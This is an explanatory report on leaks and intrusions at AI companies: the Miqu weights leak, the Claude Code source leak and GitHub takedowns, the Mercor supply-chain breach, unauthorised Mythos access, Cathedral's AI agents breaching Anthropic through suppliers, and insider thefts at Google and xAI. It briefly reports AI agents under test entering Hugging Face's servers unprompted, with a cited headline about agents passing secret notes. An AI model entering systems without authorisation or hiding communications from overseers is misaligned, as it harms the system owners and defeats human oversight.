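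### Miqu and its watermark

A user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a Mistral model to Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024, and someone posted a link on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. Users noticed that the model expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's other models and scored unusually well in tests. Some wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Others suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often published models without any announcement.

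Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. The training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

By then, a user had converted the model back into a high-precision format. This made it easier for others to modify the model, because standard tools for further training are designed for that format. The conversion could not restore the detail lost in rounding, so a weight that had been rounded to 0.06 stayed 0.06.

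Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he did not ask the site to remove the files. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no sign of a plan to take the model down. Leaving it up was probably sensible, because the model was out of date, Mistral gave away other models anyway, and a removal three days later would mostly have drawn more attention to the leak.

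Mensch also mentioned that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the maker recognise its model. He did not say how it worked. Two common methods are to shift some of the weights very slightly, in a secret pattern that the maker can later test for, and to train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question.

Quantisation weakens the first kind, a pattern of small shifts in the weights. If the format rounds weights to steps of 0.02, a shift of 0.001 changes the stored value of only about one weight in 20. A pattern spread across billions of weights can still be detectable, but a faint one may be lost. The secret question is more likely to survive rounding, and the maker can ask it even when somebody offers the model only through a website. Enough further training may stop the model from giving the expected answer.

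If Mistral gave each customer a differently marked copy, the watermark could show which customer a leaked file came from. It could not show which employee uploaded the file unless that employee had a personal copy, and it could not stop anyone from copying or running the model. Mistral knew the source within three days, but Mensch did not say whether the company identified it from the watermark or the customer admitted the leak. Meta's personal download links pointed to the leaker in much the same way, and they did not prevent that leak either. Such measures can deter only people who know about them beforehand and expect the company to act.

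### Claude Code

Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code on 31 March 2026 (30 March by some accounts), when it published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Companies usually compress this kind of program before publishing it, which makes it very hard for people to read. But Anthropic accidentally included a source map, a file that links the compressed version back to the original so that engineers can trace faults. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the source map pointed to an archive of the full source code on the company's cloud storage, which anyone could download.

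Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the team had got one of the few manual steps in the release process wrong. Roy Paz, an outside researcher, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a timeline by a competitor, relays a theory from The Hacker News that a known bug in one of Anthropic's development tools was responsible.

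The security researcher Chaofan Shou pointed out the file in a post on X, and a complete copy of the code appeared on GitHub soon after. Axios reported that developers were copying and analysing it within hours. heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) noted that Anthropic quickly replaced the faulty package. This only stopped new downloads from the original source.

An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in February 2025, and Anthropic sent GitHub takedown notices the following month. One notice listed fewer than 200 forks but included the same statement about "all or most of the forks" that Meta had used, and GitHub disabled a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). A further notice covered 15 more, and GitHub recorded that users were still forking the code while that notice was pending.

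In 2026 the same procedure went wrong on a larger scale. Anthropic's notice listed one repository and 96 forks, and again included a claim that most of the others infringed too. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes GitHub as saying it processed the notice against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". The removals had begun by 1 April, about a day after the leak.

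Many of the repositories that received takedown notices had nothing to do with the leak. Anthropic also maintains a public Claude Code repository with examples and documentation, which it allows people to fork, and developers who had forked it received notices too. One had only edited a short instruction file in his copy. This would happen if the leaked copy was in the same fork network as the public repository, because GitHub's rule would then treat them as one group.

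Cherny said the wider takedown "was not intentional", and a colleague of his attributed it to a communication mistake, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removals to the 97 repositories it had named, about 1.2% of the number first disabled. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, says this happened within hours and that GitHub could then restore the rest. Some of the other 98.8% may well have contained the leaked code, but there is no public count of how many did.

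Some of this overreach results from how the takedown system works. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice. An owner facing a fast leak has good reason to request removal of the whole network of forks, because checking them one by one takes time and new ones keep appearing. Mistaken removals harm people other than the owner. Some developers have suggested that companies put down a refundable deposit with each notice.

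Estimates of the total number of copies vary too much to be useful, and none covers private copies. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* says users had forked the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it. Kilo gives 82,000 forks for the main copy alone. Jenkins's title refers to 8,100 takedown notices, though GitHub described a single network of about 8,100 repositories. GitHub's figure is the best available because the company had to disable the repositories it was counting. The larger figures may include forks of later rewrites, or they may be wrong.

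Copying the leaked code was risky. According to Kilo, attackers registered software packages with names similar to those developers needed to build it. Unlike a torrent, which checks every piece against the original, the several thousand forks gave people no assurance that the code they downloaded was unchanged.

### Rewriting the code with AI

On the same day, Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, to rebuild the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python. He did this because he had the leaked code on his computer and his girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (Jin, 2026), he says he woke at 4 am on 31 March to a phone full of messages and published the Python version before sunrise. The earliest change listed in the repository is from 8:16 am Pacific time. Jin says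 50,000 people bookmarked the project within two hours, and by the end of the day he and others were working on a second version in another language, Rust.

Anthropic's takedown did not remove the rewrite, and Jenkins found it still online on 30 April. Jin acknowledged in notes that the first version was not a complete replacement and had fewer working parts than the original. The Decoder therefore overstated what that version did when it described such rewrites as keeping the code available despite the takedowns. The first version mostly reproduced the structure, including which tools the assistant has, what its commands are and how they fit together, though this may be the most useful part for a competitor.

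Jin called his version a "clean-room" rewrite. In a traditional clean room, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the program writes a new one from the description. The separation is evidence that nobody copied. Jin had studied the leaked code himself, and his project included a check that compared the new version with a stored copy of the old one. The label is therefore hard to accept, although his code could still be lawful on other grounds. Jenkins considers the question untested, but sees a case for treating the rewrite as an adaptation of Anthropic's work, which would normally need permission.

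Anthropic may not be able to claim copyright in much of Claude Code, because American copyright law requires a human author and reports suggest that Claude wrote about 90% of it. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that code largely created by an AI system is not protected. Jenkins is less definite, since a court might decide that engineers who direct the tool closely enough are the authors. If Venable is right, a company that lets AI write most of its software may be giving up its quickest way to get leaked copies removed. It could still turn to trade-secret law, but that requires a lawsuit, and the code must still count as a secret after the leak.

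Rewriting code takes much less work than it used to. Reproducing even part of a program with half a million lines once took a team of programmers weeks or months, which gave the owner time to take legal action, but Jin needed only a few hours. He also said that xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, gave him credit to use its Grok model and that this greatly helped. Weights can't be rewritten in this way, because nobody can read a file of numbers and write a different file that does the same thing. The nearest equivalent, distillation, takes a great deal of computing power.

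### Comparing the speeds

The longest delay came before the first public copy appeared. Meta's approved researchers kept LLaMA private for about a week, and Mistral's customers may have had the Miqu model for up to four months. Once a copy was public, enthusiasts took between a few hours and a few days to spread the files too widely for the owner to track. File size made surprisingly little difference. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, Claude Code's 60-megabyte source map downloads in about five seconds and the full LLaMA set in more than five hours, but the owners lost control of both within a weekend.

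Meta closed its download link in two hours and Anthropic had thousands of repositories disabled in about a day, but in both cases the material stayed available. This supports the argument that only prevention works, at least for material the public wants. All four leaks involved popular products with a large community of hobbyists waiting to try them. A dull internal document might sit on a public server for months without anyone copying it, and someone who steals weights for private advantage has no reason to publish them.

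| Leak | First public copy | Wide copying | Owner's response | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Soon after the intrusion | Torrent in circulation the same month; merged models later | Takedown notice to GitHub | Share unknown; merged models remained |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | 6 to 7 days after Meta announced the model | About 2 days | Download link closed within 2 hours of Presser's post; first reported takedown request within about a week; GitHub notice after 17 days | Share unknown; GitHub disabled 403 repositories, but torrents remained |
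| Miqu, January 2024 | Up to 4 months after training ended | Within 3 days | Public confirmation after 3 days; no known removal request | None known |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Within hours of the faulty release | Within hours | Package withdrawn and takedowns under way within about a day | Share unknown; about 8,100 repositories disabled, then narrowed to 97; rewrites remained |

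## Intrusions from outside and through suppliers

Leaked weights and code leave public copies that anyone can examine, but an intruder who reads a staff forum or uses a restricted model often publishes nothing. The public then has to rely on what the intruder, the company or unnamed insiders choose to disclose. In the four cases below, outsiders gained access to something a leading AI company wanted to keep private, three times through a supplier or contractor.

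### OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times reported the incident in July 2024, citing two anonymous people familiar with it. According to The Star's reprint of the article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the details were about the design of OpenAI's technologies, and the intruder did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

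Staff discussions can be useful to a rival. A thread about why a training run failed, for example, could save it from repeating an expensive mistake. But such threads are full of references that only colleagues understand, and the Times's sources did not describe particular posts, so it is hard to say whether the intruder got usable methods or fragments.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also told the board, according to *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*, a Reuters summary in Insurance Journal. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and so did not consider the incident a threat to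 national security.

A company cannot easily check such a belief alone, because it sees mainly what happened on its own systems. The FBI can obtain records from internet providers and compare an intruder's methods with those of foreign groups it tracks. A private individual can also sell what they find to a government.

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of the story. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees the year before. The statement does not cover how far the intruder got. The only public account of that comes from the two anonymous sources, who may have been repeating what executives told the staff.

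### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The intrusion also became part of a dispute over how OpenAI treated Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee who criticised its security. Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, worked on an AI safety team. He gave his side in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises Aschenbrenner's account. He said he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key methods. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident at OpenAI a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was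 unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning. According to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, he also said human resources had called the memo, which warned of theft by the Chinese Communist Party, "racist" and "unconstructive".

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, of the news site The Information, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, writes that The Information reported that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked to journalists.

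Aschenbrenner's account is much milder. He told Patel that he had written a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. "That's the leak," he said, as quoted by NDTV. He said he had taken out anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared documents this way. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner replied that the company had already published a similar timetable.

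Aschenbrenner said that the document prompted his dismissal, but that the company told him the memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, denied this, telling the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Before that denial, the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that if Aschenbrenner's statements were true, it sounded as though OpenAI had retaliated against a whistleblower.

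The public evidence on why he was dismissed consists of his recollection and the company's denial. The timing does not settle the question. If the incident he described was the forum intrusion, as the Times reported, up to a year passed between his message to the board and his dismissal. That delay is long for simple revenge, but it fits his claim that an old warning turned a minor offence into a dismissal.

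The intrusion showed that an outsider, possibly acting alone, could read what OpenAI's researchers wrote to each other. This supports his worry about the security of methods more than his worry about weights.

### Mercor, March 2026

Mercor is a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In March 2026 a supply-chain attack affected the company. In this kind of attack, attackers reach a target by compromising software or a supplier that the target relies on.

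The software in this case was LiteLLM, a free package of code that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP had earlier tampered with Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and so obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. On 27 March the group used those details to publish two altered versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran them.

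The altered versions stayed up for about 40 minutes. That was long enough to do a lot of damage, because developers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month:

- 97 million ÷ 30 days ≈ 3.2 million downloads a day
- 3.2 million ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 2,250 a minute
- 2,250 × 40 minutes ≈ 90,000 downloads

The true number was probably lower, since many programs are set to install a particular older version instead of the newest one. Each download could still give the attackers access to a different company.

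Mercor has confirmed much less than the headlines suggest. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, that it had moved quickly to contain the incident, and that outside specialists were investigating. It did not answer questions about what the attackers had taken.

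The four-terabyte figure comes from Lapsus$, a criminal gang that steals data and demands money for it. The gang published samples that appeared to include messages from Slack (a workplace chat service), records from an internal ticketing system, and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had obtained real data, but they do not verify the total. Lapsus$ was reportedly trying to sell the data, which would have given it a reason to exaggerate the amount.

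The Next Web writes that Mercor found four terabytes had been exposed, but attributes the details to court filings and the hackers. The filings are probably not independent confirmation, because a current or former Mercor user filed a class action on 1 April, five days after the attack, when the investigation had barely started. The complaint accuses Mercor of failing to protect more than 40,000 people from identity theft, and no court had ruled on it at the time of The Next Web's report.

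The claimed total, even if correct, is a poor measure of what AI companies lost. The alleged haul is about 4.15 terabytes, of which about 3 terabytes, or some 72%, are video interviews and identity documents. The rest is 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. Losing the interviews and identity documents would be serious for Mercor's contractors, whose Social Security numbers may be in the files. The documents that matter most to a rival laboratory would add little to the total, because they would be mostly text, and thousands of pages of text fit into a few megabytes.

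### Why training data and instructions are secret

A model trained only on web text can continue a passage fluently but is not very good at following requests or solving specialised problems. Companies therefore train it further on examples that people have written or graded. A laboratory might ask doctors to write several hundred difficult cases and mark the model's diagnoses against a scoring sheet. The sheet might give two points for the right diagnosis and take one off for recommending a drug without checking what else the patient takes.

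Someone who obtained that sheet would learn that the laboratory evidently thinks its model is weak at diagnosis, that it has noticed a particular mistake with drugs, and how much it thinks that mistake matters compared with others. A rival could hire its own doctors and use the same sheet the next day, without repeating the months of trial and error that went into it.

The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed secrets about how companies select data, how they tell people to label it, and their training strategies. It argues that a competitor can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. That is true if the competitor has only the finished data, but written instructions can explain much of the method. The instructions are also easier to steal than weights, because a laboratory has to share them with its supplier, which has to share at least part of them with its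 contractors.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 4 April. Meta's pause suggests that it took the danger seriously, but a careful customer would stop sending material to a supplier that had just been breached, whether or not its own secrets had been taken. According to Nolan, the reports that customers' projects were affected were unconfirmed.

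Later that month, information from the breach reportedly helped a group of outsiders access one of Anthropic's models. If so, the intruders took more from Mercor than its contractors' personal data.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened only to selected companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described the outsiders as a handful of people in a private online forum. They had used the model regularly from the day it was announced until the story appeared on 21 April.

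Besides the information from Mercor, the group reportedly had some legitimate access, because one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the forum as a private chat on Discord, a service popular with gamers and hobbyists.

That article's title is misleading because "leaked" suggests that the group released the model. Bloomberg reported only that the group used the model, not that anyone copied its weights.

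Even temporary access to Mythos could cause lasting harm. Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla said it had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the model's help. An intruder who found similar flaws could record them and exploit them after losing access to the model, until the software makers fixed them. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

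Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen, which is stronger evidence than an unsupported claim from the group. Anthropic said only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment. That statement does not show whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked. As of 23 April, when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, the group reportedly still had access and the inquiry was still open.

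David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, but he reckoned that thousands of people in those companies could probably use it. He also said that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. His first point is sensible, but the case shows only that a state could probably have done the same, for instance by recruiting a contractor, not that any state did.

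It also shows how much the stakes have risen since the intrusion at OpenAI. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the Times that the theft of the company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society. Less than two years later, Anthropic withheld a model from public release because of the harm it might do.

### Cathedral, October 2026

Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body in the American government, founded the security start-up Cathedral in 2026. On 26 October it announced that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through ordinary business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Neither side has named the software or its makers.

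Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the agents got in and on roughly which systems they reached. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these included business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*. It also said the agents did not reach source code, weights or users' conversations with Claude.

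Cathedral's list of what the agents reached is longer. Its draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, mentions meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The two lists are compatible because Anthropic's list of what stayed safe does not include staff discussions. The agents may have seen the same kind of material that the intruder took from OpenAI in 2023.

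The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated what the findings meant for national security. It also said the researchers had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before they turned to its suppliers' products. If so, the "under 12 hours" figure covers only the successful attempt. A few extra days would not deter an attacker, but the failure suggests that Anthropic protects its own software better than the products it buys.

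Anthropic also defended its monitoring in a statement quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). It said it had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it and had cut off access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. The word "some" leaves open whether the monitoring missed other activity. Cutting off access the same day may also be too slow, since agents that need less than 12 hours could reach the data before they lose access.

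The other dispute is about whether Cathedral followed the rules of Anthropic's "bug bounty", the programme under which it carried out its test. The programme pays outside researchers for finding and reporting flaws. Such programmes protect researchers from legal trouble as long as they keep to the conditions. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking them by not disclosing the full extent of its testing. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good research practice requires. This does not really answer the charge. Both statements could be true, because a researcher can look at very little data and still fail to report everything they tried.

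Both companies also have interests to protect. Investors had valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. It sells security to government agencies, and breaking into a famous AI company is good publicity. Yildirim notes that Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's public falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. No independent party has settled the dispute, and Chowdhary points out that Cathedral's report was still a draft.

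An unnamed official in the Trump administration told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, Chinese hackers might not be far behind. That inference is plausible, because Cathedral had capable AI agents and $160 million from investors, and foreign intelligence services can afford at least as much. AI agents have even broken into a company without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's servers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*).

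Yildirim writes that a so-called ethical hack exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in September 2026, a month before the similar incident at Anthropic. An employee's account can hold drafts, code and questions about unfinished work, so it may reveal some of the same things as a staff forum.

### Why suppliers are a weak point

An AI laboratory buys payroll, recruitment and sales software from other companies, hires contractors, and sends instructions to firms like Mercor. Each supplier holds some of the laboratory's information or has access to some of its systems, and each sets its own security budget.

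A company can also be exposed through its suppliers' suppliers. According to the published accounts, a compromised security scanner led to the compromise of LiteLLM, which led to the breach of Mercor, and information from Mercor helped outsiders find Mythos. Anthropic could have inspected Mercor's security before hiring it, but it would also have had to examine LiteLLM, a free library that depended on one volunteer or employee to maintain it, and the scanner that LiteLLM used.

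Popular software makes this worse, because many suppliers depend on the same few packages. The Next Web reports an estimate that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments (the rented computing systems on which most companies run their software). If a laboratory has five suppliers and each has a 36% chance of using the library, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. A laboratory that avoided LiteLLM itself would therefore probably still have been exposed to it through a supplier. For an attack to succeed, that supplier must also have downloaded a bad version during those 40 minutes.

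A supplier with several competing customers is an especially attractive target because a single intrusion can expose more than one company's secrets. An intruder at Mercor, for example, might learn what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were each trying to teach their models. The customers cannot easily avoid this risk by doing the work themselves, because they use such firms to find specialists they do not employ.

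Companies outside AI face these risks too. Cathedral's draft report calls its findings a wake-up call "for every company in America", and Chowdhary notes that any firm that buys business software is exposed in the same way. AI laboratories differ in how much a rival or a foreign government would pay for what their suppliers hold. A laboratory can reduce the danger by telling each supplier less and giving each contractor less access, though this makes the work slower and more awkward. Lindner drew much the same lesson from the Mythos case.

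### Did the core hold?

No one has reported that the intruders in any of these four cases copied a model's weights, which fits the view that companies' core systems have stayed secure. But the four cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because of who the intruders were and who vouches that no weights were taken.

| Case | Closest the intruders came to the model | Basis for thinking the weights were safe | Who the intruders were |
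|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of designs | Two anonymous sources | A private individual, in the executives' view |
| Mercor, 2026 | Possibly instructions for training | No report that Mercor held any laboratory's weights | Criminals who wanted money |
| Mythos, 2026 | Use of the finished model | Bloomberg reported use, not copying | Members of an online forum, including a contractor |
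| Cathedral, 2026 | Staff messages about advanced models, by Cathedral's account | Anthropic's statement | A security start-up in a bug-bounty programme |

As far as anyone has said, none of the four cases was a determined attempt by a foreign intelligence service to steal weights. The Mercor case is hardly evidence of how well laboratories guard their weights, because breaking into a data supplier would not have given the criminals a laboratory's weights however badly they were guarded. The other three are slightly better evidence, but intruders like these might well have failed to take the weights even from a company with poor security.

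Some invented numbers show how little such failures reveal about a laboratory's inner security. Suppose that intruders of this kind would fail to reach the weights 80% of the time if that security were weak, and 98% of the time if it were strong. Each failure then multiplies the odds of strong security by 0.98 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. Someone who began with even odds would, after three failures, put the chance of strong security at about 65%. The failures offer some reassurance, but they are far from proof, and they don't show whether the security would stop attackers with more skill and patience.

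Failed attempts by serious attackers would be better evidence, and there is a little of it. In October 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user with a support problem and sent its staff emails with malicious attachments. If an employee had opened an attachment, the group could have taken screenshots and copied data. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI found that its security controls had stopped the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes. Harris and Harris cited this attack as a sign of danger, but it could equally be a sign that the defences worked. However, OpenAI was describing its own success and could report only the attempts it had noticed.

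Anthropic's account of Cathedral's failed first days is similar. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which intruders reportedly tried the laboratory's own software directly, and the laboratory kept them out. But Cathedral was working under a programme's rules, and it stopped once it had found an easier way to something worth reporting. A thief after the weights might have used the business systems as a starting point, for instance by reading messages to learn which employees worked with the weights and then trying to deceive them. The test did not establish how well Anthropic separates the two kinds of system, which would determine whether that approach could have worked.

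The claim that outsiders haven't reached the laboratories' most important secrets is much harder to defend for methods than for weights. The intruder at OpenAI took details of designs. Cathedral says its agents reached messages about Anthropic's advanced models, and the criminals who breached Mercor may have obtained several laboratories' training instructions. If methods matter more than weights, as Aschenbrenner argues, outsiders have already reached the most important secrets at least once.

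A stolen chat log is not necessarily a disaster, because the messages are scattered and a rival would have to work out which ideas the researchers kept and which they dropped a week later. This is less of an obstacle when an intruder can read a forum for weeks, or give thousands of messages to a language model and ask for the useful parts. Outsiders can't judge how much the intruders learned because the forum posts and Slack messages are still private.

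## Employees accused of taking secrets

AI companies give engineers laptops, passwords and confidential files because they need them to work. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access, can therefore take material without having to find a way in, using the same tools and at the same hours as ordinary work. This makes the theft harder to notice than a stranger's login to a file store, since an engineer who opens a design document is almost always just doing the job.

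The three best-documented cases differ in how much a court has confirmed. In January 2026 a jury found that Linwei Ding had stolen trade secrets from Google, but much of the detail about him comes from an indictment, which gives the prosecutors' version of events. The claims about Xuechen Li come from a lawsuit by his former employer, xAI. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, with one offence, and he has pleaded not guilty.

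### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He wrote software that helped GPUs work efficiently in Google's data centres, and Google let him see confidential documents about the machines and the programs that run them. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied such documents at intervals to a personal account on Google's cloud service.

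During those months Ding was also involved with a Chinese technology company called Rongshu. In June 2022 its chief executive emailed him about an offer to become chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800 at the time, plus a bonus and shares. The emails began about three weeks after the uploads did, but they referred to an offer the chief executive had already made, so the copying did not necessarily come first. Ding then spent nearly five months in China, from late October 2022 to late March 2023, and joined meetings at which Rongshu tried to raise money. Potential investors heard that he owned 20% of its stock, according to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the U.S. Department of Justice press release announcing the first charges in March 2024.

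By the end of May 2023, Ding had founded his own company, Zhisuan. It proposed to develop software that manages large groups of chips while they train AI models, which was close to his work at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a programme for start-ups. Five days later, he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

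### What Ding took, and how to count it

The charges divide the stolen trade secrets into seven categories:

- Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. They cover the chip's internal specifications, the machines and systems Google builds around it, and the software that manages them.
- Two concern GPUs. Google buys these chips from another company, but it designed the machines that hold them and the software that lets thousands of them communicate and share out work.
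- Two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over some tasks from a server's main processor. They cover a special chip on the card and the networking software that uses it.

None of the seven categories contains model weights.

Reports on the case give different totals because the official documents count different things. In March 2024 prosecutors referred to more than 500 confidential files. In the 2025 indictment they raised this to more than 1,000 for the same period, presumably because investigators had gone through more of the account by then. After the trial, the Justice Department described more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets. The figures are compatible because the file counts also include documents that were confidential but not trade secrets.

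The dates vary for a similar reason. According to the Justice Department's account of the trial, the thefts ended in April 2023, which matches the period in the charges. The May date in the indictment is when the last upload of any confidential file took place.

### What Google's checks missed

Google restricted its most sensitive documents to employees whose work involved them, required a second proof of identity at login, and ran software that monitored data leaving its network. It also compared door-badge records with login locations and triggered an alert if an employee appeared to be in two places at once.

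Ding avoided detection for a long time by fairly simple means. His job entitled him to the documents, so the limits on access did not stop him. The monitoring software did not catch the uploads, apparently because he copied the contents into new documents instead of sending the originals. Google also relied on staff to report outside work, and he reported none.

The badge records were unreliable without camera footage to show who was holding the badge. On three days in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The colleague later told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at the office.

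On 2 December Ding uploaded more files from China, this time to a second personal account, and Google noticed for the first time. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the non-public information he held. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

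Google seems to have accepted his explanation without checking his earlier activity. It checked only around 29 December, when it learned that he had appeared in Beijing as the chief executive of Zhisuan. Staff then cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his activity history, where they found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, which Google had kept a record of all along. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

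According to the Justice Department's account of the trial, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after he signed the statement that he had deleted everything. If Google had searched his full history at the first alarm on 8 December, instead of three weeks later, the FBI might have reached the account before he made that copy.

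### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li had wider access than Ding. He joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) says his work gave him access to components of all the company's technology. The company alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. That day he also received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

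xAI is vague about what he took. It refers to "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's, and claims that the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the company's "entire code base". xAI names weights as one kind of trade secret it owns, but its account of the facts does not specify that Li copied any. A company that wants an urgent court order has a reason to describe its loss in the largest terms. It also cannot list its secrets in a public document without giving them away, so outsiders have little basis for judging how serious the loss was.

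xAI says it found the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its security software. Li had left ten days earlier, after signing a certificate that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI alleges that he also tried to hide the transfer by deleting records and disguising the files, but the security software evidently kept enough information to reveal it. The software is also supposed to prevent such transfers, but by xAI's account it did not prevent this one.

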